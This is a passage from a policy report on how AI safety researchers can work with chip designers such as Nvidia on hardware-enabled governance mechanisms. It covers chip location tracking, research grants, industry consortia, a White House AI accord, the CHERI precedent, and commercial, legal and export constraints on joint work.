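| Early November 2026 | Investigations continue; Washington grows more frustrated with smuggling | Required tracking for new official partners in Southeast Asia |
| 30 November 2026 | Huang is due to testify to Congress the next day | Made tracking compulsory for foreign neoclouds and announced new compliance posts |

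Customer demand can explain the optional software, since a company with thousands of chips wants to know which are overheating. But Nvidia would not have needed to make the software compulsory if every customer had wanted to prove where its chips were.

Researchers probably contributed to Nvidia's method of using network delays to check where chips are, since the IAPS study of delay-based checks and the H100 demonstration that Transformer reported both came before Nvidia's tool. But Nvidia's engineers could have thought of the method themselves, because people had used network delays to locate computers for years. Research may have influenced the company mostly through Congress and the White House, which took up location checks in 2025.

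Political and legal pressure fits the timing best. Huang's resignation cannot explain everything, because Nvidia was demanding tracking from new partners in Southeast Asia before he stepped down, and the investigation and the export bills also predated the resignation. Nvidia's much wider tracking requirement came 18 days after the resignation and one day before Huang's first testimony. Nvidia might have been planning it for months, and timing alone cannot prove a motive, but neither customer demand nor the research explains why it acted that week.

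The pressure came from both parties. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, asked in his opening statement whether American companies could be trusted with the country's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted every exported chip tagged to show which country it went to. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that the affair had revived efforts to pass chip legislation.

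Nvidia changed its organisation as well as its tracking policy. Business Standard reports that a new chief compliance officer will report to both Huang and the board, and that a new vice president will lead a team that assesses the national security risks of products and customers. These posts could give outside researchers contacts whose jobs do not depend on selling more chips. The company also now supports "first and best access" to leading American chips for the United States and its allies, a principle close to the GAIN AI Act's.

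At the hearing, Huang said that no company could stop smuggling alone and promised to share information with the US government. He can keep that promise without letting independent researchers test Fleet Intelligence. If the Chip Security Act passes, Nvidia will have a reason to choose the cheapest method the Commerce Department accepts. For some customers, that may be an inventory rather than a check on the chip. Researchers would be more useful to the company if the department demanded evidence that the method worked.

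## The channels between safety researchers and hardware companies

Safety researchers and hardware companies already deal with each other in several ways, which can involve advice, money, access to hardware, shared specifications or product changes. So far, advice and money have mostly passed among researchers, funders and start-ups. Chip companies readily share specifications, but mainly with one another.

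The clearest case of outside researchers getting new circuits into a large designer's chip is CHERI, a security design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International. Arm built it into a test chip called Morello, which came out 12 years after the research began. Morello is a general-purpose processor and was not designed for AI safety.

### Expert meetings

In April 2024, RAND held a workshop on hardware-enabled mechanisms with 13 experts. The US research organisation had published a design for offline licensing earlier that year. O'Gara and colleagues wrote up the workshop held in August 2024, considering for each mechanism whether it could work, how someone might attack it, and what research was still missing.

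A workshop can expose a weak idea before anyone spends money on it, and it introduces people who would not otherwise meet. But neither meeting is known to have changed a chip. Someone from a chip company can comment on a proposal without having any say in the company's next design, so the attendee list matters less than whether anyone on it can assign engineers.

### Grants

Longview Philanthropy, which directs donors' money towards reducing large-scale risks, offered $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for work on hardware-enabled mechanisms. It wanted designs that could be in use within one to five years, so it gave priority to firmware updates and to parts that fit existing chips. Individuals, universities, nonprofits and companies from any country could apply.

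Longview asked for a full prototype of location checks on leading Nvidia chips, accurate to within roughly 100 to 500 kilometres and able to work across many data centres. A basic prototype already existed, and Longview was in touch with its developers. That version relied on the server's CPU, which the chip's owner controls. Longview suggested having the Nvidia chip itself sign the reply, or setting up an encrypted channel from the chip to the distant server. It also wanted to know how well the system would withstand key theft and deliberate delays.

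The call covered several other kinds of work:

- prototypes of offline licensing, preferably on current Nvidia hardware;
- devices that limit how fast data can leave a server, with contests in which one team builds the limiter and another tries to beat it;
- sensors that measure a chip's power use, heat or electromagnetic emissions to tell training from inference;
- tamper-detecting enclosures that fit around existing Nvidia chips;
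- attacks on security features that Nvidia already sells, such as secure boot, to find flaws that no firmware update can fix.

Longview also described the adversaries it had in mind, using three categories from the CNAS report. A "minimal" adversary, such as a typical private company, isn't looking for ways to break the rules. An "overt" adversary, such as a hostile state, may break them openly. A "covert" adversary will cheat but badly wants to avoid being caught. Longview thought inspectors could check minimal adversaries without special hardware and nothing would reliably stop overt ones. It therefore focused on covert adversaries, because even a moderate chance of detection might deter them. This makes the engineering easier, because an enclosure doesn't have to be unbreakable if breaking it leaves a mark. It also means the results might be of little use against a government that no longer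 cares what inspectors find.

In its call for grant applications, Longview noted that US export controls required developers to restrict access to model weights in certain countries, which gave companies a legal reason to want data limiters. Those requirements came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025, while applications were still open (the deadline was 6 June). AI developers still had a commercial reason to protect their weights, but applicants could no longer offer them data limiters as an easier way to comply with the rule.

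The most ambitious item was a new organisation, with full-time staff, to build FlexHEG devices within two to three years. Longview considered giving it an initial $2 million to $10 million, the same range as for the whole call. Petrie and Aarne had estimated that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million, so the largest grant would have covered only their lowest estimate. Longview was looking for founders who had worked on hardware design, manufacturing and security in industry. Hiring such people may be one of the better ways to get a chip company's knowledge without a contract with the company.

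The preference for existing Nvidia chips let applicants begin without Nvidia's permission, but any project that involved new firmware would need that permission later. Little public evidence shows which projects Longview chose or what they built, so it is hard to say whether the money produced a better location check than the existing one.

ARIA's funding has a clearer result, the FlexHEG series, which ends with Aarne and Petrie's *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (2025). The first proposal was the *Interim Report* (2024) by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues. Two of its four authors worked at ARIA and one at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and none listed a chip company as an employer.

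ARIA staff helped develop an idea that ARIA then paid others to examine. An agency in that position may be slow to abandon a design, although the later reports did drop the original plan to do without inspections. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also ran a funding round for FlexHEG in 2024. These grants have given chip companies something specific to respond to, but there is no sign that any company has changed a product as a result.

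### Start-ups that build on Nvidia chips

A start-up can rent or buy an H100 with confidential computing and build a service on the chip's existing functions. Lucid Computing, for example, is developing software that would use an Nvidia chip's attestation to show where the chip is. In 2023, before most of the grants, Mithril Security worked with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, to demonstrate how secure hardware could support AI governance.

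In December 2024, EQTY Lab announced Verifiable Compute, its system for recording how a model was trained, jointly with Intel and Nvidia. Neither company had to change its chips, which made this a much easier request than a new feature would have been. They may have agreed because the system gave customers another reason to buy processors with confidential computing.

Dependence on Nvidia is also the main risk for these companies. Nvidia controls the certificates and reference values that attestation relies on, and it now has its own location service in Fleet Intelligence. A regulator may still trust a location check from Lucid more, because Lucid doesn't sell the chips. But unlike a grant-funded researcher, a start-up needs customers soon, and customers with nothing to hide are the most willing to pay.

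Nvidia also gives researchers computing time. In January 2024 it announced a $30 million contribution to a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that widens access to AI computing and tools, according to Berry's *National Institute of Standards and Technology Launches Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*. The contribution is three times Longview's maximum offer. Computing time helps researchers who want to run models on Nvidia chips, but those studying the chips' security need closed firmware and register specifications, which it does not include.

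### An Nvidia chip with an added guard

The US Department of Defense (DoD) is funding something that looks like a guarantee processor. In a project called GUARD, engineers are pairing a commercial Nvidia processor with a separate security component, which DoD calls a "root of security". The component has to establish that the environment is safe before it lets the Nvidia chip process critical information. It would also protect stored data, and the finished module should be able to respond to or recover from an attack.

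DoD's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* puts the cost at $4.8 million and lists each participant's role. The defence contractor Northrop Grumman leads design, demonstration and testing. The University of Maryland analyses vulnerabilities, the research organisation Battelle models the security, and the company NHanced will handle later hardware integration. Nvidia supplies the processors. The description mentions no change to Nvidia's circuits or firmware, so the project is stronger evidence that outsiders can build around an Nvidia chip than that Nvidia will alter one for them.

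DoD rates the maturity of a technology from 1 to 9. It expected the GUARD project to move from level 2 or 3 to level 5, at which engineers have tested the main parts together in realistic conditions. Even then, the module would need a lot more work before anyone could buy it.

The armed forces, which own the GUARD devices, want to stop an enemy who captures or hacks one in the field, and they have no reason to tamper with the guard themselves. A FlexHEG device, by contrast, might have to resist its own owner. GUARD is also for small, low-power devices, which are easier to enclose than a data-centre chip. The method of checking an Nvidia chip before it starts work may still carry over, and so might Maryland's analysis of how to attack the pairing, if DoD lets the university publish it.

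Other projects on the same list could supply parts for a guarantee processor:

| Project | Cost | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-V, led by Idaho Scientific | $7.8 million | A hardened processor on a chiplet, a small die that shares a package with others |
| Porous silicon ink, from the Army Research Laboratory | $0.6 million | A printable material that destroys electronics when someone tampers with them |
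| SAMSE, from the Army | $0.99 million | A survey of security features and known weaknesses in advanced chip packages |

ARC-V is the most relevant of the three. Idaho Scientific is licensing a processor design from Synopsys, a large supplier of chip-design software and ready-made circuits, and adding its own memory protection. DoD expects the chiplet to have commercial uses, including in data servers. A safety researcher who needed a secure processor beside an AI chip might be able to buy this one instead of designing another.

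### Consortia and shared specifications

Chip companies also meet in consortia to agree on standards that none of them could impose alone. Four of these consortia are relevant to AI chips, but safety researchers have a visible role in only two.

| Group | Hardware companies | Visible role for AI safety researchers | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra | AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia | None, though anyone can read and comment on the code | An open design for a root of trust |
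| Confidential Computing Consortium | Founders included Arm, Huawei and Intel; AMD and Nvidia joined later | None | Common definitions and open-source software |
| MLCommons | Founders included Google, Intel and Nvidia | Yes, in its work on AI risk | Tests of chip speed and of model safety |
| US AI Safety Institute Consortium | Nvidia and others | Yes | Working groups on tools, methods and standards |

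Caliptra has the most direct effect on circuits. The four companies announced it in October 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs for data centres. Any designer can copy it into a new chip. A later version added digital signatures meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

Because Caliptra's code is public, a researcher could write an extension, such as a protected counter for metering, and test it in simulation without asking anyone. The companies that maintain the design would have to support the extension for it to be accepted. Even an accepted extension might not reach chips, since each designer decides whether and when to use Caliptra. A buyer also cannot tell from the published code what a particular Nvidia or AMD chip contains.

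The Open Compute Project has also had to work out how to review code that a manufacturer wants to keep secret, a problem safety researchers share. Under its S.A.F.E. programme, launched in 2023, an approved security company examines the firmware of a data-centre device and publishes a short report that identifies the version it examined. Customers learn whether the firmware has been independently reviewed, and the manufacturer keeps its source code private. A safety organisation could ask for a similar review that covered attestation or location reports. The request would probably have more success if cloud companies joined it, because they buy the devices.

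**The Confidential Computing Consortium** began in 2019 under the Linux Foundation, and Nvidia and AMD joined in 2020. It hosts Veraison, open-source software for checking attestation reports from different manufacturers. A treaty inspector would need something similar, since a data centre might contain chips from several designers. Huawei was a founding member, so American and Chinese chip companies have had at least one place to discuss hardware security in public. This is a narrow precedent for the jointly reviewed designs that rival states would need for verification.

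**MLCommons** is best known for MLPerf, the standard speed tests for AI chips. It also develops tests of how AI models respond to dangerous requests, with help from academic AI safety researchers. The two efforts are largely separate. Combining them could be useful, because chip companies already submit results to MLPerf, and a version that required confidential mode would show how much it slows each company's hardware. Customers must currently choose between Nvidia's own figure for the slowdown and a few outside tests that disagree.

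The fourth group, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, belongs to the US government. Nvidia joined when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched it in February 2024. The consortium had more than 200 members, including AI companies, universities and civil society organisations such as the Center for AI Safety. Berry wrote in the announcement on Nvidia's blog that the company planned to contribute computing resources, advice on managing risks and making models transparent, and software for testing and restraining language models. These contributions all concern models, and the announcement included no offer to examine or change the security of Nvidia's chips.

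In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signalling different priorities. NIST may still be a good place to work on chip checks, because it has long tested cryptographic hardware and belongs to the same department as BIS. If the Chip Security Act passes, that department will have to decide what counts as a reliable check. BIS would find it easier to adopt a test method that Nvidia and outside researchers had developed together at NIST than one from either side alone.

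### The White House accord

Nvidia has made a more recent promise about AI safety. On 29 September 2026 its chief executive signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page text asks for four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including any ability to help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks.
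2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the process.

IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the companies' commitment to stop their models from gaining access to technical systems in unintended ways. The quoted commitments apply to models and include nothing about chip features. Nvidia develops models as well as processors, so it can carry out the accord without changing its hardware.

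The accord is voluntary. It sets no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Nvidia had also endorsed the Biden administration's voluntary commitments in 2023. Lisa Su, chief executive of AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, attended the September meeting but did not sign, and neither did Microsoft's Satya Nadella, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

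On 3 December, the day Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, officials met representatives of the signatories to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees meet by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI developers.

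This gives safety researchers an indirect channel to hardware companies, because most of the signatories design AI chips or are preparing to. An auditor checking whether a company monitored its models during training will need evidence, and a signed report from the chips would be harder to alter than a spreadsheet. Researchers could propose that the minimum standards accept or encourage such reports. They have less than two months, and the companies don't have to listen, so a modest proposal that uses existing attestation has the best chance.

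Nvidia is also creating a board committee for national security and export control, which Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* lists among the reforms Huang described to senators. That committee is a more natural audience for location checks than one that oversees models, and it would give researchers who want to test Fleet Intelligence someone to contact.

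### From CHERI to Morello

Researchers at Cambridge and SRI began work on CHERI in 2010, with money from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, to prevent a very common kind of software flaw. A program finds data in memory with a pointer, which on an ordinary processor is just an address. If the program sets aside 100 bytes for a message and an attacker makes it read 200, the processor will usually return whatever is in the next 100, which might include a password. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 worked much like this, and *Codasip Powers UK Digital Security by Design Innovation Contracts with CHERI Technology* cites an estimate that it caused losses of more than $500 million.

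CHERI replaces the pointer with a "capability", which holds an address, the limits of the memory the program may reach through it, and what the program may do there. The processor checks these limits on every memory access and blocks any access outside them. A hidden one-bit tag marks the capability as genuine. If software tries to forge a capability or alter one improperly, the processor clears the tag and the capability stops working.

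The group led by Robert Watson, Simon Moore and Peter Neumann first built CHERI into an experimental processor on reprogrammable chips, which engineers can reconfigure without a foundry. The group also adapted an operating system and a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions, so others could run real software on the design. Arm's engineers worked with them from the mid-2010s to fit CHERI to Arm's architecture.

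In 2019 the British government started Digital Security by Design, a programme with £70 million of public money and a further £117 million promised by industry. The government said £36 million would go towards an Arm-led project to build a CHERI test chip. Google and Microsoft were partners. Arm added capabilities to one of its existing server processors and announced the first Morello boards in January 2022. That was a little over two years after the project became public, close to CSIS's estimate of two to three years for a major design change.

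Before Arm manufactured the chip, researchers at Cambridge and Edinburgh proved mathematically that the instruction set had one of CHERI's main security properties. Meanwhile, in 2021, Watson and two colleagues adapted about six million lines of desktop software by changing only about 1,600 of them, or 0.026 percent. Arm's customers could use results like these to estimate how much work a switch would take. Microsoft's security team had estimated in 2020 that CHERI would have blocked at least two thirds of the memory-safety flaws the company dealt with in 2019.

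Arm made Morello for research, and it did not become a product. Universities and companies received boards to experiment with, but Arm did not promise to put CHERI into the processor designs it licenses to phone and server companies. Much of the commercial work on CHERI moved to RISC-V, an open instruction set that designers can extend without Arm's permission.

The British government has since put £21 million into that next stage. Lindsay, who works for the processor company Codasip, writes that almost £15 million of it is going to three companies, EnSilica, SCI Semiconductor and lowRISC, to develop chips. EnSilica is getting £5 million to develop a secure processor for critical infrastructure, using Codasip's CHERI designs. Other recipients are adapting software on a Codasip kit that emulates the processor before any chip exists. So 15 years after the research began, the first commercial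 uses are likely to be in small, specialised chips from companies far smaller than Arm.

### Why Arm took part

Arm could build Morello to try out CHERI without risking its commercial designs. By the time it agreed to build the chip, CHERI had been through nine years of publicly funded research, and the Cambridge group could demonstrate a working processor running an operating system. The government then covered much of the cost of Morello, which Arm never needed to sell.

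The long period of shared engineering probably mattered as much as the money. Researchers who have adapted their design to a company's architecture can answer its engineers' questions about speed, memory and old software. FlexHEG's developers have published careful designs but have not adapted them to Nvidia's, AMD's or Google's architectures. Their budget is also smaller. The British programme's £70 million was worth about $90 million, which is near the top of Petrie and Aarne's estimated cost range for a working FlexHEG and nine times the maximum Longview offered.

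CHERI protects the computer's owner, so Arm's customers had a reason to want it and nobody could call it a kill switch. Protection for model weights appeals to AI laboratories for the same reason. A verification feature that reports on a chip owner's training runs lacks that appeal, so a government that funded a test chip for it would also have to create the demand, through an export rule or a treaty.

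A publicly funded test chip would still remove much of the risk for a willing designer. The chip need only be a guarantee processor, which is a small control processor of the kind that Arm and several RISC-V companies already design, not a full AI processor. Engineers could place it beside an ordinary AI chip on a test board, as Northrop Grumman is doing with Nvidia's. Researchers could then attack it, measure how much it slowed a small cluster, and publish the results before asking Nvidia to change anything.

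## Commercial constraints on joint work

A commercial chip has a launch date, unlike a research group's test chip, so a feature that misses the design deadline has to wait for the next generation. Any of secrecy, competition law, export rules or the source of funding can also delay or stop a joint project.

### When a designer has to agree to a new feature

A high-performance chip usually takes two to three years to get from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. Manufacturing the first wafers takes another three to four months, and engineers then test the chips and build them into servers. *Design Conductor* (2026) gives a lower total of 18 to 36 months to bring a leading-edge design to market. Three years from the first architecture to a shipped product is a reasonable planning estimate.

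OpenAI's Jalapeño was quicker, though how much quicker depends on the starting point. OpenAI counts nine months from initial design to tape-out, while Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from mid-2024, when the company began hiring the team, to tape-out in late 2025. First deployment is planned for about a year after tape-out, so even this unusually fast project will have taken about two and a half years from hiring to product.

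*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides a chip project into 13 stages. Of these, the RTL freeze matters most to an outside researcher. After it, engineers may only fix bugs in the RTL (register-transfer level) code, which describes what the circuits do.

| Stage | What a researcher could still get changed |
|---|---|
| Planning and architecture | New circuits, protected memory and the space they need |
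| Writing and testing the RTL | A small circuit, if there is room for it and someone to test it |
| RTL freeze to tape-out | Firmware |
| After tape-out | Firmware, or circuits in a revised version of the chip |
| After sale | Firmware, or equipment outside the chip |

The freeze is the last date for agreeing to a new hardware feature, but researchers should aim for the architecture stage, when designers divide up the chip's area. Nvidia added confidential computing to the H100 late in its development, but its own engineers had asked for it.

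Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year, but each takes longer than a year to design, so the company has to work on several at once. King and Savov (2024) reported in *Nvidia says next-gen AI platform Rubin to come in 2026* that Rubin was already in development two years before its release. A researcher who approached Nvidia in early 2027 would probably have missed the chips for that year and the next, and might have to wait until the end of 2029 for the release of a chip they could influence. Nvidia also designed six Rubin chips together, including a CPU, a network card and a switch, so adding a new kind of report to one might require changes to the others.

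Firmware is much easier to change than circuitry. Programmers start writing it while other engineers are still laying out the circuits, and they can correct it after the chip is on sale. But it offers weaker protection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a firmware off-switch as the fastest kind to deploy, but warns that a sophisticated physical attack on a single part might defeat it.

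The Chip Security Act's deadlines also suit firmware. Huizenga's June 2026 text limits the first security mechanisms to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law, which rules out new circuits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculates that stronger mechanisms might not be required until about four years after enactment. Rehman considers that far too slow given how quickly AI is advancing, but a designer would need roughly that long to add a new circuit and ship the chip.

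AI tools may speed up chip design. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) lists claims by Cadence and Synopsys, which sell chip-design software, that their tools make some tasks 10 or even 50 times faster. None of these figures measures the time saved on a whole chip. If testing takes 12 months of a 36-month project and a tool makes it ten times faster, the project finishes 10.8 months, or 30 percent, sooner. Researchers would have less time to get a feature into each chip, but they would also wait less for the next one.

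### What an advanced chip costs

The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimated that a fairly large 2-nanometre chip would cost $725 million to develop. This includes about $314 million for software and about $154 million for verification (checking that the design does what it should), according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. Arm gives a similar range of $500 million to $700 million.

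These figures overstate the cost for many companies. The IBS estimate is for a company with no earlier designs to reuse, according to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* says that several start-ups produced chips on TSMC's older 7-nanometre process for $50 million to $75 million, including software. At the other extreme, Jensen Huang put research and development for Nvidia's Blackwell generation at about $10 billion, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA spent $10 billion on developing its next-generation Blackwell GPU*, but that figure covers much more than one chip.

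Researchers who want a small addition don't have to cover any of these totals, because the designer is paying for the chip anyway. The designer will worry more about the addition going wrong. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) estimates that one set of masks for TSMC's 2-nanometre process costs more than $30 million. If a faulty counter forced Nvidia to make another set, the delay could cost more than the masks, since Wong and colleagues estimate that being three months late can cost billions of dollars.

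The designer also has to find people to test the addition. Verification can account for up to 70 percent of the effort on a chip, and companies cannot hire verification engineers fast enough. Even a counter that takes up a negligible part of the silicon might need weeks of an engineer's time, which a manager would rather use to make the chip faster.

A university can make a test chip far more cheaply by sharing a wafer, and the cost of its masks, with other customers. *Chipstitch* (2025) uses a price of $20,000 per square millimetre for space on such a wafer. Space for a circuit of 40,000 logic gates would cost about $200 at that rate, although customers normally have to buy a larger area. A test chip can show that a counter works, but not that it works inside a processor with billions of transistors.

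### What confidentiality agreements allow

Designers guard their plans for future chips, firmware source code and documents explaining what each control register does. A rival could use these to copy a feature, or an attacker to look for flaws.

A chip designer may not be free to show researchers its whole design, even if it wants to. Only about 20 to 30 percent of the RTL in a typical complex chip is custom work, according to Wong and colleagues. For the rest, the designer reuses older designs or licenses circuits from suppliers such as Arm and Synopsys, and a supplier may have to approve any disclosure. The layout also reveals details of the manufacturing process. TSMC gives its customers the data they need to design for its factories, on condition that they keep it secret. TSMC also has to protect its customers' designs, so it could not show a researcher how one customer's chip loads its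 keys without that customer's consent.

A confidentiality agreement typically specifies who may see the information, what they may use it for and how long they must keep it secret. A university team under such an agreement could read Nvidia's firmware, question its engineers or test a chip before release. The team could not pass the files to another laboratory, and it would usually need permission to publish anything it learned from them. Information that is already public, or that the team obtains lawfully from someone else, is normally exempt.

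When researchers must sign an agreement to read a chip's firmware, it is hard for anyone else to check their work. Suppose a team reads the firmware and concludes that nobody can reset a counter. The team may be allowed to publish that conclusion, but other researchers can't test the reasoning without the same files. If Nvidia decides who may sign, it can limit who has the information needed to criticise the result.

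Aarne and Petrie see a need for outside checks because chip companies rush to release products before their competitors, which tends to weaken security testing, and because most buyers are poorly equipped to judge a chip's security. The open design they propose for rival states would help, but publication alone may not be enough. They mention Dual_EC_DRBG, a published US standard for generating random numbers, in which the National Security Agency is suspected of having hidden a weakness. They therefore want every design choice justified to reviewers who don't trust the designers.

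A workable compromise is for the designer to publish the whole design of the security feature and keep the rest of the AI chip confidential. The designer would also have to document every connection between the two, since a secret connection could bypass the feature. Aarne and Petrie expect firmware and logic to be easier to review this way than physical protection, which is harder to prove correct.

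The agreement also needs a date after which researchers may publish a flaw. Otherwise, a company that cannot fix its chips has a strong incentive to keep asking for more time. Security researchers often give software companies 90 days to fix a flaw, but hardware can take longer. Researchers first reported Spectre and Meltdown to Intel about seven months before the public announcement.

Signing a confidentiality agreement can also make later work harder. If a researcher who has read Nvidia's documents independently discovers a flaw, the company might argue that the finding came from them. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of the H100 by using intercepted messages and public patents. A university could get some of the benefits of both approaches by letting one group sign and keeping another away from the confidential files.

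### When rivals agree on a feature

A location check or a counter would be more useful if Nvidia and AMD both adopted it. But competition law in the United States and the European Union restricts agreements between competitors, so the companies' lawyers will want to examine any joint plan.

Rivals can usually develop a technical standard together if others can join and each company can decide for itself whether to use it. Caliptra, the open root of trust, works roughly like this. Agreeing not to sell any chip that lacks a given feature is much riskier, even if the purpose is safety. Discussing prices, customers or launch dates is also much riskier, and could easily happen when engineers ask each other when a feature will be ready.

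In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over an agreement with Daimler about cleaning diesel car exhaust. The companies were allowed to cooperate on the technology, but they had also agreed not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Chip designers could run into similar trouble if they agreed on a counter and also agreed not to offer a stronger one.

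Lawyers therefore approve agendas, attend meetings and keep product plans out of the discussion. Researchers can reduce the delay by working with each company separately and publishing one specification that both may adopt. Under a US law on joint research, companies that notify the government of their venture can limit the damages they would owe if they later lost a lawsuit.

A legal requirement would remove most of the need for an agreement between competitors. Huizenga's text requires the Commerce Department to consult chip companies, hardware security experts and academics before it makes its rules. Competitors could therefore discuss a common feature in a process run by the government. US competition law also generally allows rivals to lobby together for such a requirement.

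### Sharing chip technology with foreign researchers

US export rules cover information as well as chips. Sending controlled design files from California to a colleague in London is an export. Showing them to a foreign national in the California laboratory can also count as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Permanent US residents are exempt. In December 2024, CNAS reported that policymakers were considering widening these rules because of concern about China's progress in AI.

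The university may need a licence, depending on the information and the person's nationality. The rules for a chip and for a document about it can differ, so the university's export-control staff have to check each type of file. Applying for a licence can take months, and the government may refuse. In the meantime, a Chinese doctoral student might have to stay out of some meetings and off the project's shared drive.

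Most university research avoids the problem because the rules exempt published information and the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Research qualifies only if the researchers are free to publish it. They can let a sponsor briefly review a paper to protect a patent or remove confidential information the sponsor supplied, but they can lose the exemption if they let the sponsor veto publication of the results.

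The exemption also doesn't cover controlled information that a company provides for the research. A student could therefore help write a paper about a counter and still be barred from reading the Nvidia files the rest of the team used. A team that needs no confidential files and accepts no limits on publication avoids both problems.

### Who pays, and who can say no

A company can influence research on its own products without asking anyone to falsify a result. If it funds the work, it can choose the questions, and researchers who hope for another grant may hesitate to publish unfavorable results. If it hosts the work, it controls the equipment and can withdraw access. If it must approve the paper, it can delay publication until the product is no longer on sale.

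Reviews of medical research have found that drug trials paid for by manufacturers reach favourable conclusions more often than other trials do. There is no comparable body of evidence for AI chips, but published tests of Nvidia's confidential mode suggest treating chipmakers' results with similar caution. Nvidia's own figure for how much the mode slows performance is lower than most figures from outside tests.

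The contract is the best place to protect the researchers' right to publish. It could give the company 60 days to point out confidential information in a draft, with no power to change the conclusions, and let the researchers publish after that. It should also specify how to settle disputes over what is confidential, for example by having a neutral expert decide.

A foundation or government can pay the researchers' salaries, so that the company contributes only documents and its engineers' time. The team would still depend on the company for access, and outside funders have interests too. A foundation that has spent millions on hardware-enabled mechanisms, for example, would presumably prefer findings that they work. Researchers can guard against both kinds of pressure by publishing their test plan in advance, so that nobody can drop an awkward test, and by buying the chips from an ordinary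 seller, so that nobody can supply an unusually good sample.

Disclosure takes almost no effort. CNAS's December 2024 paper names its funders, says that one of its authors had worked for an AI hardware company, and states that CNAS keeps full editorial control. Readers can take the funding and the author's past job into account, but they can't check the claim about editorial control. A paper on a company's chip should also say what the company supplied, whether it saw a draft and what it asked the authors to remove.

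### A two-year project: a tamper-evident counter

Suppose a university in California wants to add a counter to an Nvidia chip between January 2027 and December 2028 to record how many arithmetic operations the chip performs. Firmware could read the total but not change it. Attempts to tamper with the circuit would blow a fuse and show up in the chip's signed reports. The team includes a doctoral student who is a Chinese citizen, and it works with a laboratory in Britain.

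The months in the table are illustrative.

| Months | The plan | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Study how the chip counts operations | The lawyers are still negotiating the confidentiality agreement, and some circuits belong to Nvidia's suppliers |
| 4–9 | Share the files with the whole team | The Chinese student and the British laboratory may need export licences |
| 7–15 | Design and test the counter | Nvidia's verification engineers are busy with chips that are close to tape-out |
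| 12–18 | Agree on a common version with AMD | Lawyers have to approve the meetings, and neither company may discuss its launch dates |
| 16–22 | Put the counter in a chip | The next chip has passed its RTL freeze, and the one after it may not ship until 2030 |
| 20–24 | Publish the design and invite attacks | Nvidia wants to review the paper, and outsiders cannot see the circuits around the counter |

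In the best case, Nvidia accepts the counter for a future chip by the end of the project, but the students have no finished chip to write about. Nvidia is more likely to refuse in the first few months, because the counter would do little for its customers and a mistake could be very expensive.

The team could instead build a counter around a chip that is already on sale. It would buy a server with an H100 and a CPU that supports confidential computing, then proceed like this:

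1. A program in the confidential virtual machine trains a model and calculates how many operations each step takes.
2. The program sends the count over an encrypted connection to a small circuit board inside the server.
3. A reprogrammable chip on the board adds the count to a total that it never lowers, and signs the total with its own key.
4. A sensor on the board measures how much power the H100 uses.
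5. An enclosure with a fine wire mesh surrounds the server. If someone cuts the mesh, the board erases its key and can no longer sign.

CNAS suggested in January 2024 that laboratories outside the chip companies could develop this sort of enclosure. The team might also be able to buy part of it, since *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* mentions a start-up, Tamper Sec, that is developing physical protection for existing servers.

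This version needs no confidential files, no change to Nvidia's firmware and no agreement between competitors. The team can pay for it with a grant and publish everything, so the Chinese student and the British laboratory can take part fully if the university confirms that the work qualifies as fundamental research. Nvidia might refuse to honour the warranty on a modified server, and the team would still rely on Nvidia's certificates to check that the H100 is genuine.

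The board's count would be easier to cheat than one made inside the chip because it records only what the program reports. An owner could do extra work outside the confidential virtual machine without adding to the total. The power sensor is there to catch this, since an H100 drawing close to its full power while the total isn't rising is probably doing undeclared work. The team could test the program's arithmetic by rerunning a job with confidential mode off and comparing the result with the H100's own performance counters.

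The first year would cover building the system and measuring its errors. In the second, another laboratory would try to change the total, make the power sensor give false readings, or open the enclosure without leaving a trace. It could also assess the board's security against FIPS 140-3, a US standard that defines four levels of protection for secure processors.

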